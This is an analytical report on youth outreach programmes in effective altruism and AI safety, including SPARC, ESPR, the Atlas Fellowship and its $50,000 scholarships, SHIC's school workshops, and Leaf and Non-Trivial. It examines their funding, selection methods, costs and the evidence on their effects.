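SPARC's best-documented years are 2016 and 2017, when it held more than ten classes in total on machine learning, AI safety and existential risk. Steinhardt taught machine learning, and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, taught optimisation. Christiano taught classes called "Irresponsible Futurism" and "Effective Do-Gooding". If SPARC already held three seminars a day for about ten days each summer, the two summers had room for about 60 sessions, or more if several groups met at once. AI and related subjects would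 then have made up perhaps a sixth of the teaching or less, and some of those classes were ordinary machine learning. Zhang told Davey that the instructors discussed effective altruism a lot but didn't push students to join the movement. They didn't push students into AI either.

Davey called ESPR "explicitly focused on AI risk", which was probably an exaggeration. In 2017 Open Philanthropy described its curriculum as a variety of topics, usually connected to science and mathematics. ESPR (2021) listed AI safety as one of six subjects, alongside game theory, cryptography, logic, communication and cognitive science. In 2025 *Ages 16-21 Apply to PAIR and ESPR* gave the same list with "AI" in place of "AI safety", and for 2026 ESPR advertised "AI evaluation", which means testing what AI systems can do. Safety researchers do a lot of this testing, so the classes may have changed less than their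 descriptions. PAIR spends far more time on AI, but its sample classes, such as those on information theory and how neural networks learn, would suit a future AI developer as well as a safety researcher.

SPARC now presents AI safety more clearly to donors than to prospective pupils. In its appeal to donors on Manifund, SPARC describes its teaching on AI as "more safety oriented" and mentions students interested in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. On its 2026 home page, SPARC offers quantitative skills, personal growth and subjects from causal modelling to cognitive science, but doesn't mention AI. A pupil who read only that page could reasonably expect a mathematics camp with some psychology, which is roughly what the camp offers on most mornings.

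## The Atlas Fellowship: scholarships of up to $50,000 for teenagers

In 2022 a new organisation, the Atlas Fellowship, offered teenagers a summer programme much like SPARC's, plus a $50,000 scholarship. About 200 students attended over two summers. One of Atlas's two funders collapsed before the end of the first year. In 2023 Atlas cut the scholarship to $10,000 and announced a special focus on AI. In Atlas Fellowship's *November 2023 Update* (2023), co-founder Jonas Vollmer explained why it would run no more programmes.

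### The offer

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later joined Atlas's board, announced the scholarship on Twitter on 29 March 2022. He invited the most talented pupils anywhere in the world to apply by 10 April. The economics blog Marginal Revolution shared his message in *For high schoolers* (2022). The founders' announcement, *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship*, appeared on 3 April.

The founders argued that many of the world's problems need more talented people, while much of the world's talent is at school, "rowing to get into Harvard". They wanted to free these pupils from worrying about money and prestige so that they could start on something that mattered. Their first-year offer was large:

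- $50,000 each for about 100 fellows;
- $12,000 each for about 20 fellows in a separate scheme for India;
- $1,000 and five books each for 500 finalists;
- a $1 million fund for fellows' projects.

This came to $6.74 million, not including instructors, buildings or flights. Atlas also hired tutors at $200 to $300 an hour to help fellows apply to university. It paid $500 to anyone who nominated a student it later admitted, though a nomination didn't improve the student's chances of admission.

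Fellows claimed academic expenses, which could include travel to a conference, instead of receiving the scholarship as a lump sum. Atlas decided each claim separately. The money didn't expire, and many fellows had spent very little of theirs by early 2023. At the end of that year Atlas still owed about $3.1 million in grants, according to its 2023 tax filing. Fellows drew another $688,100 in 2024, after the programme had closed, according to Impala's *Atlas Fellowship Inc*, which reproduces text from the tax filings. At that rate the money would last until 2028.

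### How Atlas chose its fellows

Applicants in 2022 had to be between 14 and 19. Atlas lowered the minimum age to 13 the next year and continued to accept school-leavers on a gap year. The 2023 application had three stages:

1. A preliminary form took 30 to 60 minutes.
2. A set of short written answers took two to five hours.
3. Selected applicants had a 30-minute video interview, and some had further interviews, alone or in groups.

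Atlas wanted original arguments more than polished essays. It asked applicants, for example, whether aliens would probably prefer human cooking or human music. In the first year, applicants also had to read an essay on AI risk, analyse it and argue against it.

One sample puzzle involves four people. Aisha is studying Brett's genes, Brett is studying Carmen's, and Carmen is studying Darius's. Brett has a particular gene, Aisha and Darius don't, and nobody knows whether Carmen does. Is anyone who has the gene studying someone who lacks it? The answer is yes, though it may seem to depend on Carmen. If she has the gene, she is studying Darius, who lacks it. If she doesn't, Brett is studying her. Leah, the pupil whose school has no mathematics team, could solve this as easily as Maya, but Maya may be more likely to have seen the well-known puzzle that this one disguises.

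The Atlas Fellowship looked for four traits and expected a promising applicant to have at least three. Intellectual ability could mean an olympiad medal, original research, a serious personal project or a high test score, such as 1500 out of 1600 on the SAT. Agency meant taking on ambitious projects without being told to. An affinity for truth meant seeking out challenges to one's opinions and changing one's mind when the evidence warranted it. Curiosity could be about anything, including the customs of medieval Chinese peasants. Atlas encouraged applicants from unusual backgrounds who had no medals or scores to try the problems, saying that anyone who could solve them would do well.

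A better test helps Leah only if she hears about the scholarship. Critics complained that Atlas found many of its fellows through olympiad networks, though the $500 reward gave people outside those networks a reason to tell others about it. Lumiere Education, a tutoring company, says that over 7,000 people applied in 2022 and that Atlas selected 128. Atlas counted 111 fellows. Either figure would mean that fewer than one in fifty applicants succeeded.

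### The two summers

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scholarship | $50,000, or $12,000 in India | $10,000 |
| Programmes | four in Berkeley, one near Oxford | three in Berkeley |
| Length | 11 days | 9 to 11 days |
| Students who attended | 111 (106 in the tax filing) | 88 |
| Students per programme | 8 to 31 | 21 to 35 |
| Atlas's expenses | $3.5 million | $4.5 million |

The first year's fellows came from 18 countries. The expenses for that year come from Atlas's 2022 tax filing and can't include all the scholarships, because a hundred of them would cost $5 million. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which received Open Philanthropy's first grant on Atlas's behalf, may have paid for some.

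In 2023 Atlas spent more on premises ($1.13 million) than on scholarships and other grants (about $1 million), although it earned $364,000 in rent. Its total spending that year was about $50,000 per attending student, even with the smaller scholarship.

Atlas invited applications again in April 2023, in a second post titled *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship*. The core classes covered forming accurate beliefs, markets, agency, mathematical modelling and integrity. Machine learning and the risks of advanced AI were electives, alongside game theory, climate change and ending poverty. This is hard to reconcile with the "special focus on artificial intelligence" that Atlas promised on its website. Perhaps the staff expected AI to come up in most discussions, whatever the class. They also asked applicants to consider when AI language models would win gold at the International Mathematical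 Olympiad, and planned sessions on US–China relations.

After the summer, fellows could join eight-week projects that other fellows ran, such as studying deep learning with a tutor or modelling infectious diseases with a professor. They could also apply to the Atlas Fund for money to start their own projects. One fellow helped write a proposal for an international agency to verify AI systems, as part of a report for the United Nations. But of the four initiatives Atlas said it had backed with grants in 2023, only one was about AI safety. The others were a school attendance system, an educational platform in Indonesia and a project to monitor air pollution in India.

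Atlas surveyed its first fellows straight after the programme and again several months later, and more than 80% replied. They rated their satisfaction at 9 out of 10 both times. The typical fellow also reported using reasoning techniques about once a week, up from once a month before the programme. Atlas thought the programme had been fairly transformative for about 30% of them. These are good results for a summer camp, but the fellows were judging their own habits, and Atlas reported no figures for similar students who hadn't attended.

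Atlas could have surveyed its finalists for very little extra money, since it was already in touch with them because it owed each of them $1,000. The finalists had come close to winning a place, so the survey would have roughly compared fellows with applicants who narrowly missed out.

### Who paid, and what became of the FTX money

| Date | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $5 million |
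| By June 2022 | Future Fund | $5 million |
| December 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $1.8 million |
| April 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $2 million |

The four grants total $13.8 million. Open Philanthropy made the first one to help talented students "pursue highly impactful careers", as part of its effort to expand the community working on global catastrophic risks. Atlas, however, told applicants that it didn't select for agreement with its values, and that it designed the programme more for intellectual and entrepreneurial development than for changing career plans. Both organisations could have been sincere, since a funder may expect that students who learn to think clearly will choose the causes it favours. Still, Open Philanthropy might have been disappointed if a fellow started a successful company in another field, which Atlas would have considered a success.

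Open Philanthropy also expected Atlas to do applied research on how to run talent searches and scholarships on a large scale. The grants could therefore have been useful even if the first fellows achieved little, as long as other programmes could learn from the results.

FTX's bankruptcy in November 2022 left some grantees without money they had been promised, while others tried to return money before a court could order them to, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report. The administrators of a bankrupt company can sue to recover some of the payments it made before it failed, even if a grantee has already spent the money.

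Half of Atlas's $5 million had gone through Effective Ventures, the charity behind the Centre for Effective Altruism. In *Habryka's quick takes*, Habryka, who runs LessWrong, pointed to a settlement in which the charity's American arm agreed to return everything it had received from FTX in 2022. This was about $22.5 million, including $2.5 million earmarked for Atlas. Effective Ventures said that its projects wouldn't have to contribute, and another participant in the discussion said that Atlas would have no shortfall as a result. Somebody else had therefore covered the repayment, and Habryka guessed that it was Open Philanthropy. If so, Open Philanthropy's real spending on Atlas was $11.3 million.

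The other $2.5 million is harder to trace. Atlas took in about $11.5 million in 2022 and 2023, of which $8.8 million came from Open Philanthropy and about $400,000 from rent and interest. The remaining $2.3 million could be most of the missing Future Fund money, or it could have come from other donors. Grantable's *Atlas Fellowship Inc*, a compilation of tax data, also lists $3 million that Effective Ventures passed to Atlas in 2023, which complicates the tracing because Effective Ventures had been holding money from both funders.

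### The dispute over $50,000

According to the EA Forum's entry on Atlas, a rejected applicant publicly asked on 4 February 2023 why a hundred teenagers needed $50,000 each from Open Philanthropy. The applicant had attended SPARC and was friends with many fellows. SPARC and ESPR already attracted excellent students without paying them, and the applicant had heard from friends that many Atlas fellows' parents could afford university. The applicant estimated that giving $50,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation, which supplies mosquito nets, would save more than ten lives.

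The applicant also guessed that a $25,000 scholarship would attract 80% to 90% of the same people. If so, halving the scholarship would have saved $2.5 million on 100 fellows and lost 10 to 20 of them, which means Atlas was paying an extra $125,000 to $250,000 for each fellow it would otherwise have lost. Their places would have gone to the next-best of the 7,000 applicants, who were probably very good. The larger scholarship makes sense only if the fellows it brought in were far better than their replacements.

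One of Atlas's defenders believed the $50,000 scholarships could be worth the money. If a few people have most of the impact, one student from the top 1% may be worth more than ten from the top 5% given $5,000 each. The defender also thought it reasonable to pay students from rich families, because it takes a bigger offer to attract them. This is coherent as a talent search, but it gives the most money to the people whose lives it changes least. Other commenters worried that a large prize would attract opportunists, and thought a modest one would test commitment better.

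One fellow said the prize also affected people who didn't win, because it gave every applicant a reason to study the essay on AI risk carefully and think of a good reply. For an olympiad competitor, that might have been the first serious encounter with the subject. The prize is also an unusually strong inducement to offer a fourteen-year-old.

Others stressed what a young person could do with the money. One commenter had supported his early research by selling corporate software and teaching mathematics, and wished he could have some of that time back. He compared Atlas to the Thiel Fellowship, which gives young people $100,000 for their own projects. Someone replied that Atlas fellows could spend the money only on academic expenses, which made little sense if the purpose was freedom, and the commenter conceded the point. The alternative, a grant from one of the movement's funds, was slow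 to arrive and required a clear plan. Fellows valued being able to pay for tutors, conferences and small projects, which most university scholarships don't cover. One fellow's parents could pay for university but probably wouldn't have funded the year of possibly unpaid work abroad that the fellow was considering.

For other fellows, the $50,000 mainly meant less debt. One had a place at Cambridge but might not be able to take it up. Even with the scholarship, this fellow expected to owe about $150,000 after a degree at a leading university. Graduates with large debts often need a well-paid job right away, so a scholarship could make it easier to go into research or charity work. Fellows would see that benefit only several years later, and only if they still wanted such work.

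People soon began arguing about smaller purchases too. The applicant repeated a rumour that Atlas had spent $10,000 on a coffee table. The organisation that had since bought the table from Atlas said that its price was about $2,200 and that it was a moving sculpture, with a hidden magnet that drew patterns in sand. The table attracted far more attention than it deserved, since Atlas's premises cost about 500 times as much in 2023.

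### The poll of fellows

Vollmer had asked the fellows who would benefit from a full scholarship, one that paid all the costs of university. One of the 50 to 60 who replied published the results during the dispute:

| Answer | Fellows |
|---|---|
| Parents were already paying for everything | 7 |
| Already had a full scholarship | 9 |
| A full scholarship would help their career or mean fewer loans | 36 |

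Only about one in seven said their parents were paying for everything, so the well-off fellows the applicant had heard about were probably a minority. Twenty-three said they could attend a better university if money were no concern.

A critic called the question poorly worded because fellows might suspect that Atlas was considering full scholarships, and even a small chance of getting one would give them a reason to say it would help. The fellow who had published the results accepted that people who needed money were more likely to reply, but didn't think the incentive was strong enough to make them lie. Among the fellows this person had talked to about it, 12 couldn't easily afford university and five could, but they were acquaintances, so this adds only a little evidence.

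A more basic problem with the wording was that nearly anyone can say a free degree would help their career, including someone whose parents could pay for it with little sacrifice. The poll would have been more useful if it had asked about family income, or what each fellow would have done without the $50,000. It also couldn't show whether the money had attracted better applicants, since everyone who answered had already applied and won.

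Atlas accidentally ran a rough test of that question. In April, two and a half months after the dispute began, it invited applications for scholarships of $10,000. It had scheduled two summer sessions and planned to add more if enough strong candidates applied. It ran three programmes and chose 99 fellows, just under its maximum of 100, so the smaller scholarship seems to have been enough to fill the places. It is unknown whether the very best applicants stayed away. By 2023 the programme was also better known and had happy alumni to recommend it, which would have partly offset the smaller award.

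Vollmer didn't attribute the cut to the dispute, and the loss of the Future Fund might have forced it anyway.

### Why Atlas closed

Atlas announced its closure nine months after one commenter in the dispute asked critics to give the project a few years before judging it. Vollmer said he had consulted fellows and advisers and thoroughly evaluated the programme's effects. He gave three reasons for the closure.

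He had hoped to reach hundreds of students a year, but funders were now unlikely to pay for that. He didn't mention FTX, though its collapse had removed Atlas's only other large funder. At 2023's cost per student, a programme for 300 would need about $15 million a year, more than the two funders had granted Atlas in total. Some costs, such as premises, would rise more slowly than the number of students, but the plan still needed a very rich funder to stay interested for many years. SPARC, which is far cheaper to run, survived the loss of Open Philanthropy's support. Organisers who want to expand later would be wise to start with a programme that is worth running even if it never grows.

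Vollmer also wrote that Atlas had helped exceptional young people pursue ambitious projects, but "to a lesser degree than I initially hoped". Programmes rarely admit this in public. He gave no figures, so readers can't tell whether the effect was small or his hopes were very high. The first fellows had attended only about a year and a half earlier and most were still students, so he couldn't have been judging their careers and was presumably looking at early signs, such as the projects they had started. One likely explanation is that Atlas selected pupils who already worked on ambitious projects without prompting, so it had less to add. A programme that chose less accomplished pupils might change them more, though fewer of them would go on to do exceptional work.

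One fellow, who had since worked for Atlas as a counsellor, estimated during the dispute that about 60 fellows planned to study computer science, mathematics or something similar, and that there were fewer than 500 full-time AI alignment researchers at the time. If five of the 60 joined them, the field would grow by at least 1%. This could still happen despite Vollmer's disappointment, because the fellows would need several more years of study first.

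His last reason was that AI was advancing fast, and he and other staff thought they could do more good by working directly on AI safety. Anyone who teaches teenagers about AI risk full-time faces the same choice. The people best able to explain the problem can often work on it themselves, and if they expect advanced AI within a few years, they have reason to do so rather than wait for their pupils to start. Recruitment programmes therefore risk losing staff just as the subject becomes more urgent. SPARC is less exposed to this risk because its director also has a university job.

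## From school workshops to selective online courses: SHIC, Leaf and Non-Trivial

The Atlas Fellowship spent about $50,000 per student in its final summer. Other organisers have tried to reach teenagers much more cheaply, at first by visiting ordinary classrooms and later by teaching selected pupils online. Those who visited classrooms spoke to more than 25,000 pupils and identified three whom they had clearly drawn into effective altruism. Two online programmes, Leaf and Non-Trivial, now attract more than 3,500 applicants a round for about 500 places. It is still unclear how much they change what their students go on to do. Leaf has tested this against a comparison group once, for a residential course in 2023, and the result was disappointing.

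### Talks and workshops in schools

In 2012, medical students at James Cook University in Australia started the Run to Better Days, an annual charity relay of about 1,000 km. The 15 to 20 runners stopped at schools along the north-eastern coast to give talks inspired by *The Life You Can Save*, the philosopher Peter Singer's book on world poverty. Catherine Low, a former teacher, collected the results of this and similar projects in *High School EA Outreach* (2019). By then about 35,000 people had heard a talk, roughly 70% of them high school pupils.

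The organisers knew of only two listeners who had been greatly influenced by a talk, and both were university students. One was Peter McIntyre, who had already read Singer's book and was giving away about 30% of his income. He later joined 80,000 Hours and now advises Leaf and Non-Trivial. The relay seems to have had more influence on the people who ran it, since seven of those involved pledged to give part of their income to charity.

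The organisers rarely heard from pupils again. In 2015 they collected contact details for five to ten interested pupils at each of ten schools and wrote to them for a few months, but got little response. The organisers lived hundreds of kilometres away, and the pupils' age limited how much personal contact was appropriate.

Students for High-Impact Charity (SHIC), a project of the nonprofit Rethink Charity, launched in 2016 with a fuller course. It covered ethics, global poverty, animal welfare, climate change, existential risk and career choice, with AI safety as a small part. In a "giving game", pupils compared charities and decided which one would get a real donation. SHIC mostly avoided the term "effective altruism", partly so parents and teachers wouldn't worry that it was recruiting for a movement.

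SHIC first asked university students to set up groups in schools. It found 11 volunteers in six countries, but none of them succeeded. It also asked pupils to teach the course to their friends, and 98 prospective leaders had an introductory call. At least 82 pupils started the course and at least 21 finished it, though SHIC thought the true numbers might be four times higher.

In 2018 SHIC switched to paid instructors, who reached 2,580 people at 40 institutions that year, mostly high schools around Vancouver. Bullock and Low report in *SHIC Will Suspend Outreach Operations* that 56% of them attended a single session of about 80 minutes, while most of the others attended three. Schools were keen, and a quarter of those SHIC contacted booked a workshop. Of the 20 teachers who answered a survey, 19 were satisfied. Two other teachers found the material on existential risk too alarmist for 14-year-olds,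 but the instructors suspected that the material reassured pupils, many of whom already thought human extinction much more likely than experts do.

### What the surveys found, and why SHIC stopped

*Students for High-Impact Charity* (Bullock, Low et al., 2018) reports surveys of pupils before and after the longer workshops. Beforehand, only one of the 325 pupils who named a charity they would give to chose one that SHIC considered effective. Afterwards, 84 of 131 did (64%). The increase is less impressive than it looks, because pupils had just attended a workshop about the charities SHIC counted as effective and only had to remember the name of one.

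SHIC could match the earlier and later answers of only 168 pupils. Their knowledge and attitudes had improved slightly on most questions. There was no significant change in whether they planned a career that would do as much good as possible, which was the question most relevant to recruiters. Many pupils had already said at the start that they did, which left little room for improvement.

About three months after the workshops, SHIC emailed 662 pupils another survey, and 58 of them started it. Four described something they had done as a result of the workshops: two had raised money for recommended charities, one had become a vegetarian, and one was trying to eat less meat. The pupils who responded were probably the most enthusiastic, so four may be close to the total number who acted among all 662.

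SHIC had decided that its most important measure of success was whether pupils came back. At the end of the workshops, 18% said they were interested in more. SHIC then sent several hundred invitations to an advanced workshop in November 2018, and five pupils came. Two of them returned in December.

Bullock and Low announced in early 2019 that the workshops would stop. They still thought some form of school outreach could work, but they expected donors to be less interested and believed staff would achieve more on other projects. Some readers objected that SHIC's failure to measure an effect didn't prove there was none. Baxter Bullock, SHIC's co-founder, later argued in Low's collection that the important effects would appear when former pupils chose a degree or a career, and that SHIC didn't have the resources to follow them for that long. He was right about the timescale, but the low turnout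 still counts against the workshops. Some pupils lived far away or were busy, but a pupil who doesn't come back for a second workshop seems unlikely to change career because of the first.

Brenton Mayer, who had co-founded the relay and then moved to 80,000 Hours, added up the results of all the projects in the collection. More than five years of full-time work had persuaded three students to join a university group or change careers, and another 10 to 20 to eat less meat or raise money for recommended charities. Mayer thought these results were poor compared with those of running a university group.

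He guessed that more than three-quarters of the measured success came from just part of this work, mostly Low's. While teaching at a girls' school in New Zealand, she gave three 16-hour courses to 41 pupils aged 16 to 18. Two stayed involved, and one of them switched from medicine to microbiology, intending to work on global risks to public health. Low concluded that her success had probably depended on already knowing the pupils and being available to support them afterwards. This fits Shlegeris's later objection that the other projects were too short and unselective. Low suggested that organisers instead recruit highly promising pupils for a longer programme.

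One contributor to her collection, Jamie Harris, went on to do this. He had taught SHIC's course as a club at a college of about 2,400 students near London. Attendance fell from about 20 to 10 in the first year and from 15 to 8 in the second, and nobody took up his offer to discuss their career plans.

### Leaf's pilots

Harris took over Leaf in 2022, after another team had run a first residential course. The numbers below come from Leaf's *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots*, which he published in May 2024.

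| Dates | Programme | Applicants |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | Residential course, 16 places | about 70 |
| Summer 2022 | Residential course | 174 |
| Early 2023 | Online courses on choosing a degree and on global problems | 138 |
| Summer 2023 | Residential course, about 50 places | 755 |
| Autumn 2023 | Online course on history | 153 |
| Early 2024 | Online courses on mathematics, AI and history | 1,563 |

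The 2021 team had no track record and a basic website with stock photographs, but it found strong applicants by contacting about 200 schools, and all 16 pupils it chose turned up. Emailing schools worked less well in 2022, when 174 people applied, fewer than Harris had hoped. According to Harris, 36% of those he admitted had the top grade in every subject at GCSE, the exams British pupils take at about 16, compared with 0.6% nationally. The 2022 course seemed to shift pupils' views on which problems matter most, but few stayed as involved as he had hoped, and some seem to have felt overwhelmed.

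For 2023 he planned a more ambitious course, the Changemakers Fellowship. Pupils aged 16 to 18 would spend a week at an Oxford college, then get a mentor's help with projects and university choices. He described it as a chance to explore "ambitious aims like preventing human extinction".

### The near-miss comparison of 2023

To get better evidence than participants' own opinions, Harris and the researcher Michael Noetel ran a near-miss comparison three months after the course, adjusting statistically for differences between the two groups. Leaf reported some positive changes, but fewer than one might hope for given the cost. Harris guessed that the course was about a third as cost-effective as the 2022 one, even though he had more experience and had spent more time on it. He gave up residential courses indefinitely.

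His public account doesn't give an effect size or the number of pupils compared, though Leaf offers a 50-page internal document on request. The numbers must have been small, because the course had only about 50 places. Suppose 50 participants and 50 near misses all replied, and the course had doubled the share who changed their choice of degree, from 20% to 40%. The margin of error on that difference would be about 18 percentage points either way, and a study of this size would miss the effect about four times in ten. If only half of each group replied, the margin would be 25 points. A disappointing result could therefore mean that the course did little, or that it did a fair amount but the study was too small to show it clearly.

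The two groups may also have differed in ways that the adjustment couldn't remove. Harris had planned to give some places to the keenest pupils from his online courses and to a few who had attended the year before. If the study included them, their enthusiasm would have made the course look more effective than it was, but having already learned much of what Leaf teaches would have made it look less effective. Rejection may also have discouraged some of the applicants who narrowly missed a place, which would exaggerate the benefit of getting one.

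Some rejected applicants may have joined Non-Trivial or read about the same problems on their own, which would make Leaf's counterfactual effect smaller. The November follow-up was well timed to find out whether final-year pupils had changed the degree they were applying for, but much too early to learn anything about careers.

The fall in estimated value since 2022 may be partly due to the stricter method. Harris seems to have had no comparison group for the 2022 course, so he may have overestimated its value.

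His next decision was reasonable even though the results were uncertain. Pupils on the autumn history course reported changing their university and career plans about as often as those who had spent a week in Oxford, and an online course costs far less. If both have a small effect, the online course is better value. However, the pupils' reports can't show that it has any effect, because pupils on the Oxford course had reported similar changes, and that course then did poorly against a comparison group.

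### How 63 teenagers first heard of effective altruism

The Oxford course may have added little because many of its pupils already knew some of the ideas. In Leaf's *Empirical data on how teenagers hear about EA* (2023), Harris examined forms from pupils who had been offered a place on the Oxford course or the autumn history course. Two-thirds of the Oxford group said they had heard of effective altruism before hearing about their course, compared with 41% of the history group.

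There were 63 pupils, aged 15 to 18 and living in Britain. Harris sorted their written answers twice, first by what seemed to be the earliest or main source and then by every source they mentioned.

| Source | First or main source | Mentioned at all |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf | 14 | 18 |
| Non-Trivial | 7 | 8 |
| A class or teacher | 5 | 9 |
| A school or other club | 4 | 9 |
| Peter Singer | 4 | 6 |
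| A friend | 3 | 13 |
| LessWrong or the rationality community | 2 | 3 |
| 80,000 Hours | 1 | 3 |

Thirteen of the pupils gave no usable answer to the first question. Of the other 50, 21 had first heard of effective altruism through Leaf or Non-Trivial. Leaf was bound to score well in a survey of its own successful applicants, so its lead is weak evidence about British teenagers in general. But the result suggests that programmes for teenagers often recruit from each other. A pupil who joins Non-Trivial one year and Leaf the next could be counted as a success by both.

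When Harris counted every mention, friends came up more often than anything except Leaf, though they were rarely the first source. They may matter more for keeping someone interested than for introducing the idea. Harris was surprised by how many pupils had heard of effective altruism at school, but David Moss replied that education also ranked high in his surveys of the wider public. He also pointed out that a sample of 63 people gives imprecise estimates. If seven of them give the same answer, the true share could be anywhere from about 5% to 21%.

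Leaf now reaches more newcomers. Leaf (2026) reports that half the students on its winter courses had not come across effective altruism, 80,000 Hours, Non-Trivial or a popular rationalist blog in the previous three months. Only 6.4% had spent more than ten hours on such material.

### "Dilemmas and Dangers in AI"

Leaf first ran its AI course from 24 February to 31 March 2024. According to a notice published by STEM Learning, the course was open to pupils in the last three years of school, and most successful applicants would have top GCSE grades. It would include Oxford and Cambridge-style tutorials and talks by professionals who work on existential risks from AI. Afterwards, pupils could apply to research a particular risk, work out a long-term career plan in weekly calls, or join a Leaf version of an AI safety course from BlueDot Impact. One group of earlier alumni was making a podcast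 about effective altruism and its limitations.

Leaf offered the AI course alongside two others. *The Mathematics of Morality* shows how quantitative reasoning can guide ethical decisions, and *History to Shape History* covers lessons from the past. According to Leaf, the mathematics course received five times as many applications as the AI course and ten times as many as the history course. If each of the 1,563 applicants chose one course, about 1,200 applied for mathematics, 240 for AI and 120 for history.

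Harris took this as a reason to build courses around school subjects, but the history course was also built around one and did worst. The history course had run only a few months earlier, so some of the most likely applicants had already taken it or may have preferred to try mathematics. Part of the total came from a former student's TikTok video, which had 100,000 views. Leah, whose school has no mathematics team, could come across a video like that as easily as Maya.

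Fewer pupils applied for the AI course, but those who took it were keener to continue. Among its Fellows (the students with the most support), 68% signed up for a further course, compared with 32% on the other two. Students rated all three courses highly, although Harris had put much less work into the AI one. The 240 applicants who chose a course on the dangers of AI might be more useful for recruiting future safety researchers than the 1,200 who chose one on mathematics. Interest in the AI course may also have grown since early 2024, as it has in Kairos's programmes.

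Giving pupils real work proved harder. Leaf arranged online work experience for six pupils at five organisations. By May 2024, one placement had clearly succeeded, one had probably left the organisation worse off, one had stopped early, one had never started, and two had only just begun.

### Cheaper courses and more applicants

The early 2024 courses cost about £30,000 in total. Harris put this at £250 for each Fellow who finished, or £40 for each person who completed a course at any level, including those who worked through the material alone. Leaf could have taught more than 150 Fellows for what Atlas spent on one student in 2023. Atlas might still have been better value, but only if each place had a very much larger effect.

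Money was still a problem. Leaf had more than 3,500 applicants in summer 2024, but when it asked for $90,000 on the crowdfunding site Manifund, it raised nothing. Its main funding was an early 2023 grant from the EA Infrastructure Fund, an effective altruism grant-maker. The grant had lasted longer than expected because online courses were so cheap. To save more, Leaf planned to replace discussion groups of about five with seminars of 10 to 30. In summer 2025, it taught 367 students, about twice as many as the summer before, at half the net cost to its funders. By then, Carina Initiatives, the foundation that supports FABRIC's camps, had agreed to fund it.

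In 2026 Leaf opened its courses to pupils outside Britain and asked parents who could afford it to pay. The usual fee was about $200, and about 40% of families paid nothing.

| | Winter 2026 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 3,901 | 3,580 |
| Share accepted | 11.2% | 13.5% |
| Students who earned a certificate | 320 | 364 |
| Fees from parents | $45,000 | $59,000 |
| Surplus over direct costs | about $10,000 | about $19,000 |

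The surplus excludes the cost of running the organisation between courses, so Leaf still needs donors. Relying on parents' fees also risks pushing Leaf to offer more help with university applications, which it has always advertised in its flyers and which may be the main thing parents are paying for.

Leaf was especially proud that 87% of its winter students earned a certificate, up from 68% in the previous round, and credited clearer communication and better organisation. The published summer figure was 76%, but this appears to be a share of all the students Leaf accepted, while the winter figure counts only those who enrolled. As a share of accepted students, completion hardly changed, at about 73% in winter and 75% in summer.

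Leaf's evidence that the courses influence students is still self-reported. In winter 2026, 82.5% said that their views on the world's most pressing problems had shifted. They rated how far their career plans had changed at an average of 5.1 on a scale from 1 to 10. These answers may overstate the courses' influence, because teenagers often change their plans over five weeks anyway, and the students know which answers the organizers hope for.

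Leaf is now large enough for a better near-miss comparison than the one in 2023. With 400 students and 400 near misses, the margin of error in the earlier example would fall from 18 points to about six. But rejected applicants can take the course on their own, and 657 people completed it that way in winter, so the comparison would show what seminars and mentors add to the reading. That would be useful to know because they account for most of the cost of an extra student.

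### Non-Trivial's research programme

Non-Trivial is a free, entirely online programme that helps pupils carry out their own research project on AI or another problem they consider important. According to Leaf, the programme has three increasingly selective stages. Pupils first learn how to choose and investigate a question. The best become Fellows, who spend eight weeks developing a project with an individual mentor and may receive a $1,000 grant. The strongest Fellows then receive scholarships for further work. Three of these scholarships are worth $10,000 each, and the rest are worth at least $2,000.

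In 2026 the first stage had 3,823 applicants for 532 places, and 417 pupils finished it. Non-Trivial then accepted 137 Fellows from 26 countries, about one in 28 of the original applicants, and 125 of them completed a project. It awarded the Fellows $21,000 in grants and $42,000 in scholarships. Most Fellows therefore received little or no money, whereas every Atlas fellow in 2022 had a scholarship. Non-Trivial awards money for results as well as promise, which gives pupils a reason to finish.

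The two main stages cost about $300,000 to run, or roughly $720 for each pupil who finished the first stage. If the whole cost is assigned to the Fellows, it comes to $2,400 each, which is still below SPARC's $3,300 to $5,000 per student. Non-Trivial also works with its Fellows for eight weeks, compared with eleven days at SPARC.

Non-Trivial selects students partly by a puzzle test, but the scores look too high. The median accepted student scored just below the 99.9th percentile for adults, which only about four in 3,800 ordinary adults would reach. Non-Trivial's applicants are far from ordinary, but more than 260 of those accepted scored at or above that median. Some may have used AI, despite new checks that year to exclude dishonest applicants. Teenagers competing for a place may also try harder than the adults whose scores set the percentiles.

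A five-week course can reveal things that a test misses. After the winter 2026 courses, Leaf referred 43 graduates to Non-Trivial. Twenty of them had never applied there. Non-Trivial had rejected the other 23, but changed its mind after seeing how well they had done at Leaf.

### The union of Leaf and Non-Trivial

At the start of 2026, Leaf and Non-Trivial still ran separate programmes and described a merger as one possibility. Later that year, Non-Trivial moved under Leaf's legal umbrella as a US nonprofit. Jonah Boucher, Leaf's managing director, now leads both full-time. The programmes remain distinct, so a pupil can take a Leaf course on a school subject and then apply to Non-Trivial to do research.

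In 2026, Leaf had 684 graduates and Non-Trivial had 125 Fellows. Leaf aims to roughly double their combined total to 1,600 students over the next school year. Fees will cover only part of the cost. Leaf's two surpluses in 2026 came to about $29,000, a tenth of what Non-Trivial's programmes cost. The rest depends largely on Carina Initiatives, which has promised several years of funding. Because Carina also funds FABRIC, a change in its priorities would threaten ESPR and PAIR as well as Leaf and Non-Trivial.

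## AI safety groups at Harvard, MIT and other universities

Leaf graduates who still want to work on AI risk when they reach university will probably look for a club there. The clubs at Harvard and MIT offer free dinners, a 24-hour office, and visits from researchers at the leading AI companies. Open Philanthropy has given about $3.1 million to the organisation behind these two clubs, while a typical club elsewhere might spend $7,500 a year.

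### How the two clubs began

Alexander Davies started the Harvard AI Safety Team in spring 2022, when he was an undergraduate doing machine learning research. Other students had already spent a semester handing out copies of *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk, and running reading groups and weekly dinners. Davies wrote individually to people who had become interested in AI safety, and nearly all of them joined. Davies (2022) reported in *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team* that after three months the club had more than 15 active members, nearly all of whom were seriously considering a career in the field. He had admitted only people who were already considering one, so that proportion is mostly a selection effect.

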